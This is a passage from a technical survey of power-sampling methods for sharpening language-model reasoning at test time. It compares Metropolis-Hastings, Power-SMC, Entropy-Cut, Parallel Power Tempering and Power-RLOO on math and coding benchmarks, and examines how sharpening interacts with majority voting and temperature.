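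The method was faster than Metropolis-Hastings in every test. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the time per question fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and the smallest speedup was from 0.63 minutes to 0.25. Accuracy on MATH500 was nearly the same as with Metropolis-Hastings for the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models (75.8% against 74.8%, and 70.8% against 70.6%). On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 75.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 56.7% to 79.3% with Qwen2.5-32B. Two accurate samplers of the same distribution wouldn't differ this much.

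Simpler methods sometimes did better than Scalable Power Sampling. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a majority vote over 16 traces scored 78.9%, three points higher. With DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA-Diamond, low-temperature sampling scored 43.0%, compared with 36.4% for Scalable Power Sampling.

Ji and colleagues also tried sharpening DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with GRPO. Their method added 1.0 point on MATH500, 2.5 on HumanEval and 3.1 on GPQA-Diamond. Most of the gains for models without GRPO training were much larger, as expected if GRPO had already sharpened the distribution. They also report that 83.3% of the GRPO model's answers to 100 MATH500 questions were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That comparison overstates the loss of variety, since a model that is right more often will repeat the right answer more often.

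### Weighting a population of partial traces

Power-SMC, which Azizi and colleagues published in February 2026, generates 64 traces in parallel. It uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of methods that track a changing distribution with weighted samples. It samples each trace's next token at temperature 1/α and multiplies the trace's weight by Sₜ, the same sum of p(j)^α that determines whether Metropolis-Hastings accepts a revision.

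In the two-token example, about 4 of every 13 traces would start with a and 9 with b. After the second token, each trace that starts with a has a weight of 1 and each that starts with b has a weight of 1/3, ignoring a factor from the first token that all the traces share. The total weights are 4 for a and 3 for b, the same ratio as 0.16 to 0.12.

Without a correction, a few weights would soon dwarf the rest over a long trace. Every 64 tokens, the program therefore computes the effective sample size, which estimates how many traces still carry substantial weight. It rescales the weights to sum to 1, then divides 1 by the sum of their squares. If the result is below 32, the program duplicates traces with high weights, drops those with low weights and makes all the weights equal again. At the end, it picks one trace at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

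Azizi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the best temperature for this purpose among all rules that don't look ahead. It is the only temperature at which the weight doesn't depend on which token the program drew. The weights then differ only because the model is more certain along some traces than others. A trace loses weight when the model is uncertain at many steps, so this resampling resembles confidence filtering done while the model is still writing.

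The model's confidence may be low at the start of a correct trace, when it is choosing an approach. Power-SMC therefore raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 76.2% with this gradual start and 74.0% without it. Removing the resampling lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

Across four models and four benchmarks, Power-SMC had the highest accuracy of the methods that require no training in 13 of 16 cases, though its lead over Metropolis-Hastings on MATH500 was only 0.6 to 1.6 points. It also beat choosing the most probable of 64 complete traces, by 4.5 and 4.7 points on MATH500 with the two Qwen2.5 models. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis-Hastings took 10 to 43 times as long.

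These times depend on having spare GPU capacity. Power-SMC generates 64 traces' worth of tokens, more than Metropolis-Hastings does at the lengths typical of MATH500. It is fast because the GPU handles all 64 traces at once, which a server busy with other users' questions might not be able to do.

### Restarting at decision points

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu returned to Metropolis-Hastings in May 2026 and changed only the choice of where to restart. In the two-token example, a restart at the second token can never turn a trace that starts with a into one that starts with b. Real traces have the same problem on a larger scale. If a model chooses its proof strategy at token 10 of a 600-token solution, a restart at a random token resamples that choice only one time in 60, so most revisions change only the details.

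Entropy-Cut tends to restart where the model becomes less certain. It computes how much the next-token entropy rises from one position to the next, counts any fall as zero, and chooses restart points with probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise. It uses the rise rather than the level because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. Because the restart probabilities depend on the trace, the acceptance rule needs an extra factor to keep the same target distribution. The entropies come from model runs that the sampler already needs.

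To test whether rises in entropy mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues restarted MATH500 solutions from positions in the top tenth and the bottom tenth of entropy rises, 16 times each. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of restarts for the top tenth and 47% for the bottom tenth. A restart at a sharp rise is therefore moderately more likely to change the answer.

They also prove how the number of revisions needed grows in an idealised tree of solutions, where entropy rises only at real decisions and by the same amount each time. It grows with the number of decisions in a trace under Entropy-Cut, and with the length of the trace divided by the position of the first decision under random restarts. The proof covers a sampler that revises full-length traces. The difference is smaller when the sampler builds the trace in blocks, because random restarts reach an early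 decision more often while the trace is still short.

Entropy-Cut scored higher than random restarts in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 5.9 points. Zhou and colleagues tested six of these combinations for statistical significance, and the improvement was significant in two. They also compared Entropy-Cut with choosing the most probable of several complete traces that used at least as many tokens. Entropy-Cut scored higher in all six comparisons when the traces came from ordinary sampling, and in five of six when they came from low-temperature sampling.

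Their tests include their own versions of the two rival methods, so they offer a check on the original results. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500, original paper (%) | MATH500, Zhou and colleagues (%) | HumanEval, original paper (%) | HumanEval, Zhou and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 68.3 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, random restarts | 74.8 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
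| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | 78.2 | 60.4 | 51.2 |
| Power-SMC | 76.1 | 78.9 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-Cut | – | 79.0 | – | 59.9 |

On MATH500, the three newer methods score within a point of each other. On HumanEval, both rival methods scored lower than low-temperature sampling, although a competing paper's implementation of a method may not be the best one. HumanEval scores are also hard to compare across papers. For the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du measured 32.9%, while Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0%.

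The speed advantages disappeared in this comparison. On MATH500, Entropy-Cut, random restarts and Power-SMC took similar amounts of time, Scalable Power Sampling took nearly twice as long, and all of them were about ten times slower than ordinary sampling. Differences in software may partly explain the conflicting results. Azizi and colleagues used a standard library without a specialised engine for running models, while Zhou and colleagues used vLLM, an engine designed to keep a GPU fully occupied. Power-SMC's extra traces would add little time only if the GPU had spare capacity.

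### Exchange between flat and sharp chains

With strong sharpening, a sampler rarely leaves a plausible but wrong solution, because almost any revision looks worse at first. With weak sharpening, it moves around freely, but its final answer is less reliable. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) runs several Metropolis-Hastings samplers at once, each with a different sharpening strength α, and lets them swap traces. The method is called Parallel Power Tempering (PPT), after parallel tempering, an established technique in physics.

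After each round of revisions, the program considers swapping the traces of neighbouring samplers. It makes the swap with probability

min(1, exp[(α_sharp − α_flat) × (log p(flat trace) − log p(sharp trace))])

If the flatter sampler has the more probable trace, the swap always happens. If its trace is less probable, the swap may still happen. For example, with exponents of 2 and 4, the chance is e⁻², or about 14%, when the flatter sampler's trace has a log-probability lower by 1. The program already has both log-probabilities, so a swap needs no further model runs. The final answer comes from the sharpest sampler.

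PPT also corrects a flaw in Karan and Du's implementation, which regenerates text only up to the trace's current length, so that a trace that ends early can never grow again. In PPT, a revision can run to the full length allowed at that stage. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than those in the earlier papers:

| Benchmark | Unmodified (%) | Metropolis-Hastings (%) | Power-SMC (%) | GRPO (%) | PPT (%) |
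|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.8 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| HumanEval | 84.9 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.1 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 |

The gains from power sampling are much smaller here than with the Qwen2.5 models. The original sampler did slightly worse than no sharpening on MATH500, and Power-SMC lost almost eight points on the AIME problems.

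Swapping explains only part of PPT's lead. On MATH500, a single sampler that generated as many tokens as PPT scored 85.6%, several samplers that never swapped scored 86.0%, and PPT scored 88.0%. On the 60 AIME problems, the figures were 75.3%, 76.7% and 78.3%, so swapping solved about one more problem. PPT beat the samplers without swaps in all six comparisons, across two models and three benchmarks.

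PPT uses the GPU's parallel capacity to get more from power sampling in roughly the same waiting time, but it doesn't reduce the computation required. With four samplers on Qwen3-8B, the revisions for a LiveCodeBench problem took 37.2 seconds, compared with 36.1 for one sampler, and the memory for stored intermediate results rose from 0.86 to 3.21 GiB. But in a separate test, four samplers took 2.1 times as long as one, and with three samplers on Qwen3.5-9B, the time rose from 43.8 to 75.4 seconds.

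Theodoropoulos and colleagues also compare Qwen3.5-9B with what they call frontier models. With PPT, it scored 85.9% on GPQA-Diamond, 93.3% on the AIME problems and 84.9% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 85.4%, 95.0% and 84.6% on the same benchmarks.

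## Do power samplers reach their target, and does reaching it help?

Metropolis-Hastings, Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC would all reach the power distribution with unlimited computation. In practice they use only ten revisions per block, eight continuations per candidate or 64 parallel traces, so their gains might come from something other than the power distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined how the three samplers behave on realistic compute budgets. They also trained models to match the power distribution directly, to see whether a closer match improves accuracy. They concluded that the samplers work as a search for likely traces, and that a closer match helps only some models. Their evidence that the samplers fall short of the power distribution is stronger than their evidence about the effect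 of reaching it.

### What the samplers do on a realistic budget

Talwar and colleagues ran Metropolis-Hastings chains of 400 revisions and compared them with a hill climber that omits the acceptance rule's correction for how likely the program was to propose each version. As α rose, the correction mattered less and the chains settled on one likely trace. This is probably because proposals at a temperature of 1/4 are nearly deterministic, so their probabilities vary little from one ending to another, while the exponent multiplies every difference in log-probability by four. A new ending whose log-probability is lower by 10 contributes a factor of e⁻⁴⁰ to the acceptance ratio, so the chain almost never accepts it.

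A chain that stops moving may be stuck, or it may be sampling correctly from a power distribution that puts most of its probability on one trace. Starting several chains from different traces would help distinguish these cases, because stuck chains would end in different places. Karan and Du observed that their sampler becomes a pure hill climber as α approaches infinity, and they expected an intermediate α to work better for reasoning. They also found that power-sampled answers to MATH500 kept a noticeable spread of log-probabilities, while GRPO's were concentrated at the top. That comparison pools answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that the chains explored the possible answers to any one question.

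The weakness of Scalable Power Sampling is its average over sampled continuations. Talwar and colleagues argue that when continuations are hundreds of tokens long, the terms differ so much that the largest one determines the average. The method would then pick the candidate with the most probable continuation, whatever the value of α. Ji and colleagues derived bounds on the estimate's bias, but the constants in these bounds grow exponentially with the number of tokens still to come. At any realistic length, the bounds are far above 1, the largest error a probability can have, so they don't rule out a large bias. Ji and colleagues describe them as a loose worst case, in which every continuation is equally likely.

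Some of Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is less extreme than this. Accuracy was best with α at 4 or 5 and tended to fall at 8, which shouldn't happen if α made no difference. They also used a leave-one-out correction, the jackknife, which can produce negative probabilities when a single continuation dominates. If candidate a beats candidate b only because of one exceptional continuation out of eight, leaving that continuation out reverses the result, and the corrected probabilities are 1.875 for a and −0.875 for b. Ji and colleagues showed that negative values were possible but saw none in their experiments. Either single continuations dominated less often than Talwar and colleagues suppose, or the candidates' own probabilities usually decided the choice whatever the continuations were.

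Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 traces and α = 4 and found that the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, all 64 traces descended from only six distinct beginnings. Azizi and colleagues had reported a milder version of the same problem. The effective size at their first check was 14.5 when the full exponent applied from the start and 27.5 when it rose gradually over 100 tokens. The gradual increase helps only at the beginning of a trace, though, and the average effective size when resampling occurred was still about 18.

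How much this matters depends on what the user wants. For a single answer, it matters only whether answers from many separate runs would follow the power distribution. Shared ancestry within one run doesn't show whether they would, and neither does a plot in which Power-SMC's samples for one MATH500 question have almost the same log-probability at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. For several answers, the collapse is a serious problem if they all come from one population. This explains why pass@k results appear to conflict. Azizi and colleagues ran the sampler separately for each answer and reached about 98% with 16 answers on MATH500, while Talwar and colleagues took all the answers from one run and got poor results.

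*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) tries to repair the collapse by replacing the usual resampling, which gives all surviving traces equal weight, with a rule meant to preserve diversity. It keeps the rest of the algorithm. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), published a month after the critique, uses Power-SMC's population to estimate how uncertain a model is. This estimate needs the weights to represent the whole distribution, so collapse could harm it more than a search for one good answer.

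Direct tests of convergence are rare because nobody can list all the traces of a real model. Ji and colleagues ran one on their imaginary model that adds 2 and 2, which has only four possible traces. Their own method came close to the power distribution on a small budget, while Metropolis-Hastings stayed closer to its low-temperature proposals. This is weak evidence about how either method would behave on a model with 150,000 choices at every token.

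### Sharpening as reinforcement learning

To test the target without relying on a sampler, Talwar and colleagues used a link between sharpening and training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p is the original model, π the model in training, r(y) the reward for trace y, and β the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ p)

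where the average is over traces from π, and the KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log p(y) over the same traces. Now let the reward be proportional to the original model's log-probability:

r(y) = β(α − 1) log p(y)

Substituting this reward gives

J(π) = β E[α log p(y) − log π(y)]

The power distribution is π_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all traces. So α log p(y) equals log π_α(y) + log Z, and

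J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_α)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π is exactly the power distribution. The reward needs no labelled answers, and neither β nor the unknown Z affects the result.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) had stated the same identity in May, crediting the log-probability reward to earlier work by Huang and colleagues. If the reward is log p(y), the exponent α is 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to a penalty of β = 1/3.

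Training on checked answers still differs from sharpening, despite the identity. For any reward, the best distribution is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), a standard result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the probability of every correct trace rises by the same factor, however unlikely the trace was. With the log-probability reward, probability shifts from unlikely traces to likely ones, whether or not they are correct.

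### Power-RLOO

Power-RLOO is Talwar and colleagues' method for training towards the power distribution. It freezes the original weights and trains a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to them. For every token in a sampled trace, it computes the value log π(token) − α log p(token), then adds up the values from that token to the end of the trace. It compares this total with the average for the other traces in the batch at the same position and makes tokens with lower totals more likely.

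The model samples at temperature 1/α throughout, which already supplies the p(v)^α part of each next token v's weight under the power distribution. The adapter therefore has to learn only ζ(v), the part that depends on later tokens. To do this, it must add (1/α) log ζ(v) to each logit, up to a constant. In the two-token example with α = 2, the adapter should leave the logit of a unchanged and lower that of b by 0.55.

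In Talwar and colleagues' runs, sampling at low temperature put the model closer to the target before training began. But a low temperature can also move a model further from the target. In the same example, the KL divergence to the power distribution is 0.06 for the unmodified model and rises to 0.14 at a temperature of 0.5.

Power-RLOO trained the model with exponents of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, using 200 steps at each and 320 traces per step, or 256,000 traces in all. The training loss equals the KL divergence to the power distribution minus log Z. Since Z is unknown, a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it remains. This form of the KL divergence also penalises a model only lightly for missing some of the target's likely traces altogether. Power-RLOO therefore gives better evidence of progress than the samplers do, but not proof that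 the model reached the target.

### Is selection enough?

Talwar and colleagues also built a simple control that makes no attempt to sample from the power distribution. It generates 16 traces at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest total log-probability and replaces the rest with copies of those four. They compared this with ordinary best-of-N, choosing by either the mean or the total log-probability. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with α = 4 and at most 1,564 tokens per answer. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and GPQA means GPQA-Diamond:

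| Method | Qwen base, MATH500 | Qwen base, GPQA | Qwen Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen Instruct, GPQA | Phi, MATH500 | Phi, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, mean | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
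| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | – | – | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement on the Qwen base model, raising its MATH500 score from 39.0% to 63.1%. Power-SMC adds another 7.5 points, and the control achieves nearly all of that gain. On MATH500, the control is within a point of Power-SMC for all three models. On GPQA, the control is 1.5 to 3.2 points worse than Power-SMC and also worse than low temperature, although Power-SMC gained almost nothing there.

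Ordinary best-of-N is a less convincing substitute. Choosing by the mean matches Power-SMC on MATH500 only for Qwen Instruct, and trails it by 3.4 points on the Qwen base model and 2.8 on Phi. It leads on GPQA by less than a point for each model, or about one question out of 198. These results agree with the sampler papers better than the critique's conclusions suggest. For the Qwen base model on MATH500, Azizi and colleagues measured 67.0% for best-of-64 and 71.5% for Power-SMC, close to the 67.2% and 70.6% in the table. Ji and colleagues' method beat best-of-32 in all 12 comparisons, across four models and three benchmarks.

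Pruning partial traces therefore seems to matter more than choosing among finished ones, at least in mathematics. The exact weights seem to matter little, since a crude rule that keeps the most likely partial traces does about as well. That result weakens the claim that the samplers work because they follow the power distribution. It doesn't show that looking for likely traces is a mistake, because the crude rule is itself a strong form of sharpening.

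### Does a closer match improve accuracy?

If a model samples exactly from the power distribution, more sharpening (a larger α) raises its accuracy on a question as long as correct traces tend to be more probable than incorrect ones, and lowers it once that reverses. This is because the derivative of expected accuracy with respect to α equals the covariance between correctness and log p(y) over traces of that question. *Power Distribution Bridges* also expresses the gain from an ideal power sampler as a covariance.

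Power-RLOO scored highest on both benchmarks for Qwen Instruct. On MATH500, it beat best-of-N by 1.4 points and low temperature by 3.0. On GPQA, it scored 41.0%, answering about nine more questions correctly than best-of-N (36.5%) and about twelve more than low temperature (35.1%). According to the paper's discussion, best-of-N beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in the table Power-RLOO scored higher for both models on which training succeeded.

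For Phi, Power-RLOO beat low-temperature sampling by only 1.9 points on MATH500, while Power-SMC beat it by 4.9. On GPQA, none of the methods made a clear difference. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening needs a base model already well suited to the task. This only partly explains Phi's results, because Power-SMC's gain shows that Phi's likely traces contained useful information. Power-RLOO's training may have stopped further from the target on Phi, or the target may be worse for Phi than what Power-SMC actually produces. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

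The evidence is also limited. Every training run used the same random seed, so a run with a different seed might give different scores, and the largest gain is on the benchmark with only 198 questions. The tests covered three models with no more than about 7 billion parameters, too narrow a sample to establish which kinds of model benefit. They also left out programming, where Karan and Du, as well as Azizi and colleagues, found some of their largest gains over GRPO.

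The trained models do lose variety, as expected. For Qwen Instruct on MATH500, pass@k fell as α increased, but at α = 1.5 it was still higher than the unmodified model's for large k. Talwar and colleagues suggest that mild sharpening makes correct reasoning that the model seldom samples more likely. A plain temperature of about 0.67 might have the same effect, since Orly and colleagues found that tuning a single temperature to k captures much of the available gain in pass@k.

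### The collapse into short answers

The Qwen base model has no Power-RLOO scores because training made its answers very short and useless. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the power distribution. Short traces tend to be more probable than long ones, and raising probabilities to the fourth power greatly increases this advantage.

Suppose a model gives one short answer, without working, once in 1,000 attempts. Otherwise it writes 600-token solutions, each with a log-probability of −60, so there must be about e⁶⁰ of them. With α = 4, the short answer has a weight of (10⁻³)⁴, or 10⁻¹². Each long solution has a weight of e⁻²⁴⁰, and their combined weight is e⁻¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸. The power distribution would therefore give the short answer almost every time. Real solutions aren't all equally probable, but even one with a log-probability of −20 would have a weight of only about 10⁻³⁵.

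The samplers showed no such collapse. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answers from Karan and Du's sampler averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the unmodified model, and those from Ji and colleagues' sampler averaged 667, compared with 640. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoid this collapse because they never get close to the power distribution. Choosing answers by total log-probability, which has the same bias, scored 62.6% on the Qwen base model, compared with 67.2% for choosing by the mean. Azizi and colleagues noticed a milder effect with the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, where applying the full exponent from the first token tended to cut reasoning short. At low temperature, the model's HumanEval score fell from 46.8% to 40.8%.

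Instruction tuning may protect a model by teaching it to write full solutions, which is how Talwar and colleagues explain the success of training on Qwen Instruct. But Power-RLOO learns only from traces sampled during training. If a short answer is too rare to appear among 256,000 traces, training can't reinforce it, even if the power distribution gives it a high probability. The good scores on Qwen Instruct could therefore also come from a model that had not reached the target.

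The problem could be worse for models that reason at length, but with a limit of 1,564 tokens, the experiments couldn't test this.

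## Can sharpening and voting be combined?

A program can sharpen a model's distribution, sample several traces from it and take a vote. The two methods partly work against each other, because voting helps more when the traces have different errors, and sharpening makes traces more alike. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that greedy decoding, the extreme case of sharpening, gives the same trace every time, so a vote adds nothing.

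### More correct traces, fewer correct votes

The accuracy of a single trace depends on the total probability of the correct answer, but the result of a large vote depends only on which answer is most common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of traces grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong answer approaches 1 if the correct answer is more probable and 0 if it is less probable.

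Sharpening can therefore help single traces and hurt the vote. Suppose a test has two problems. On the first, one trace with a probability of 0.50 gives the right answer, and five traces with 0.10 each give five different wrong answers. On the second, three traces with 0.15 each give the right answer, one trace with 0.40 gives a wrong answer, and another with 0.15 gives a different wrong answer. The power distribution with α = 2 changes the totals as follows:

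| | Model | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, correct answer | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Problem 1, each wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Problem 2, correct answer | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Problem 2, leading wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Average accuracy of one trace | 47.5% | 55.2% |
| Accuracy of a very large vote | 100% | 50% |

A vote adds up the traces that share an answer, but the power distribution sharpens each trace separately, so an answer reached by three modest traces loses probability relative to an answer reached by one strong trace. If sharpening acted on the answers' total probabilities instead, the answer with 0.45 would stay ahead of the one with 0.40, and a vote would need fewer traces to identify the most probable answer.

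Pass@k doesn't reveal this failure because it depends only on the total probability of correct traces, not on how the votes divide among answers. On the second problem, pass@8 falls only from 99% to 92%, although a large vote is now almost always wrong. A high pass@k is useful when a system can check each answer, for example by running unit tests.

### Power weighting on real models

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (August 2026), Yang, Sun and Ma looked for this effect in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used 1,140 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, 498 competition problems from LiveAoPSBench and 503 university physics problems from PHYSICS. They drew eight traces per problem at a temperature of 1, then counted the votes of those same traces in several ways. Programs rarely match exactly, so for BigCodeBench they used ModeX, which finds the dominant response in a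 graph of similarities between responses.

Their power vote draws no new traces. Ordinary sampling already produces a trace y with probability p(y), so multiplying its vote by p(y)^(α−1) gives it the influence it would have under the power distribution. With α = 4, each vote counts in proportion to p(y)³. The last column of this table shows SoftSat, their proposed correction:

| Benchmark and model | One trace (%) | Plain vote (%) | Power vote (%) | SoftSat (%) |
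|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
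| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

The power vote beat a single trace in seven of the nine settings but lost to the plain vote in seven, by as much as 18.5 points.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons. The first, which they call coverage mismatch, is the effect shown in the two-problem example. In one setting, power weighting raised the correct answer's average share from 0.433 to 0.464, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from +0.132 to −0.072. The second, dose mismatch, is that the same exponent changes the distribution far more on some problems than on others. With α = 4, a trace counts about 20 times as much as another if its log-probability is higher by 1, and about 10¹³ times as much if it is higher by 10. For α close to 1, they show that the KL divergence from the original distribution is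 roughly (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the traces' log-probabilities, and this variance differs between problems.

The reported averages suggest that almost all the weight went to a single answer on each problem. The correct answer's average share is 0.464, so its average lead can't be lower than 2 × 0.464 − 1 = −0.072. The reported lead equals this minimum, which it can reach only if a single wrong answer holds all the incorrect weight on each problem. The share also equals Ministral's power-vote accuracy on LiveAoPSBench, as it would if one answer received all the weight every time. The power vote therefore seems to have amounted to picking the most probable of eight traces. This may largely explain its losses, since earlier work found that the most confident trace is right less often than the majority answer.

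A more direct test is to vote over traces from separate runs of a power sampler. Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B on 1,118 questions from MoreHopQA, a test of multi-step question answering. A vote over eight runs of Power-SMC scored 91.06%. A weighted vote over the eight traces inside a single run scored 91.14%, gave the same answer on 99.55% of the questions, and took 2.6 seconds per question instead of 19.5. But the comparison didn't include a plain vote over ordinary traces, so it doesn't show whether power sampling helped or hurt. A fair comparison would include a plain vote with enough extra traces to match the compute used by power sampling.

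### How SoftSat limits the weights

SoftSat replaces each trace's log-probability with its rank among the traces for the same problem, so the size of the gaps no longer matters. If u is the share of traces that are no more probable than this one, the trace's weight is proportional to exp(β s(u)), where

s(u) = 1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))²

The main tests used β = 1. The weight rises quickly through the lower and middle ranks and levels off at the top, so no single trace can dominate. SoftSat also limits each weight to between 0.75 and 17 times the average.

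With eight traces, these settings give weights of 0.75, 0.75, 0.90, 1.03, 1.12, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15, from least to most probable. Where answers can be matched exactly, the weighted vote is close to a plain vote that breaks ties in favour of the more probable traces. It can overturn a lead only when the count is 4 to 3, the leader's votes come from the four least probable traces, and its rival's come from the three most probable.

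SoftSat beat the plain vote in five settings, tied in one and lost in three, by at most one point. It gained an average of 0.9 points on BigCodeBench, where ModeX uses the weights differently, but only 0.1 on the other two benchmarks. It avoids the power vote's large losses mainly by staying close to the plain vote. In a further test of Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best β rose from 0.25 with four traces to 2 with 32, so stronger weighting may work with larger pools. However, the best β was chosen on the same tasks used for the reported results.

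### EM-INF with a vote

Sharpening each token has a similar limit. Agarwal and colleagues combined EM-INF with majority voting on the 83 AMC problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. EM-INF matched an ordinary four-trace vote with about a third of the compute, but its benefit shrank as they added traces. They attribute this to the loss of diversity. Another explanation is that voting and sharpening both remove occasional sampling errors, so EM-INF helps less when a larger vote would already correct them.

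The four-trace vote was also easy to match. In the paper's main results, it solved only two more of the 83 problems than a single ordinary trace. If the vote used the paper's default temperature of 0.1, its four traces would often have been nearly identical.

Results from one model on 83 problems aren't enough to establish how entropy minimization and voting interact. *Entropy Regularization*, which lowers entropy through training and measures only pass@1, lists this as an open question.

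### Which temperature suits a vote?

Researchers have studied voting with temperature more thoroughly than with any other form of sharpening. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH at temperatures from 0.1 upward. As the temperature rose, single traces became less accurate, but votes with enough traces for the result to settle became more accurate, often peaking near 1. With fewer traces, the best temperature was lower.

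A higher temperature may put a better answer in the lead, but the lead is usually narrower and takes more traces to detect. The paper's rough statistical test requires about 34 traces to detect a lead of 20 percentage points and about 540 to detect a lead of five points. The real numbers can be up to twice as high because the test treats the counts for the two leading answers as independent.

Li and colleagues also propose adjusting the temperature during sampling. Their program draws five traces and compares the gap between the top two answers with a threshold. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is too small, raises it by 0.1 if it is large, and checks again halfway through the budget. With 40 traces on MATH, this added 0.9 points on average across 15 models and all starting temperatures. It added only 0.2 points when each method used its best starting temperature, so the rule mostly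 compensates for a poor starting temperature. The rule lowers the temperature when the vote is close, which is when sharpening can most easily change the winner.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, tested 13 models on 200 MATH problems with a vote over 128 traces. They also tested 13 models on 100 programming problems from MBPP, where a problem counted as solved if any program passed the unit tests. That makes the second measure pass@k. The table shows the average number of points lost compared with each model's best temperature:

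| Temperature | Majority vote, MATH | Any correct program, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Very low temperatures hurt both voting and pass@k, but voting did best at a lower temperature than pass@k. Although the models and tasks differ, this is expected because voting requires correct answers to be common, while pass@k requires only one. A temperature tuned for pass@k may therefore be too high for voting.

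The best temperature also depends on the model. Du and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models tuned to the task. Their method, TURN, chooses a temperature without labelled answers. It measures average token entropy at a range of temperatures and picks the point where the logarithm of entropy begins to curve upward. Beyond that point the text seems to break down, because one unsuitable token makes others more likely. When Du and colleagues raised the temperature but kept the text fixed to the greedy output, entropy stayed low. On MATH, TURN scored an average of 0.3 points below the best temperature for each model, while the best single temperature for all models scored 0.8 points below.

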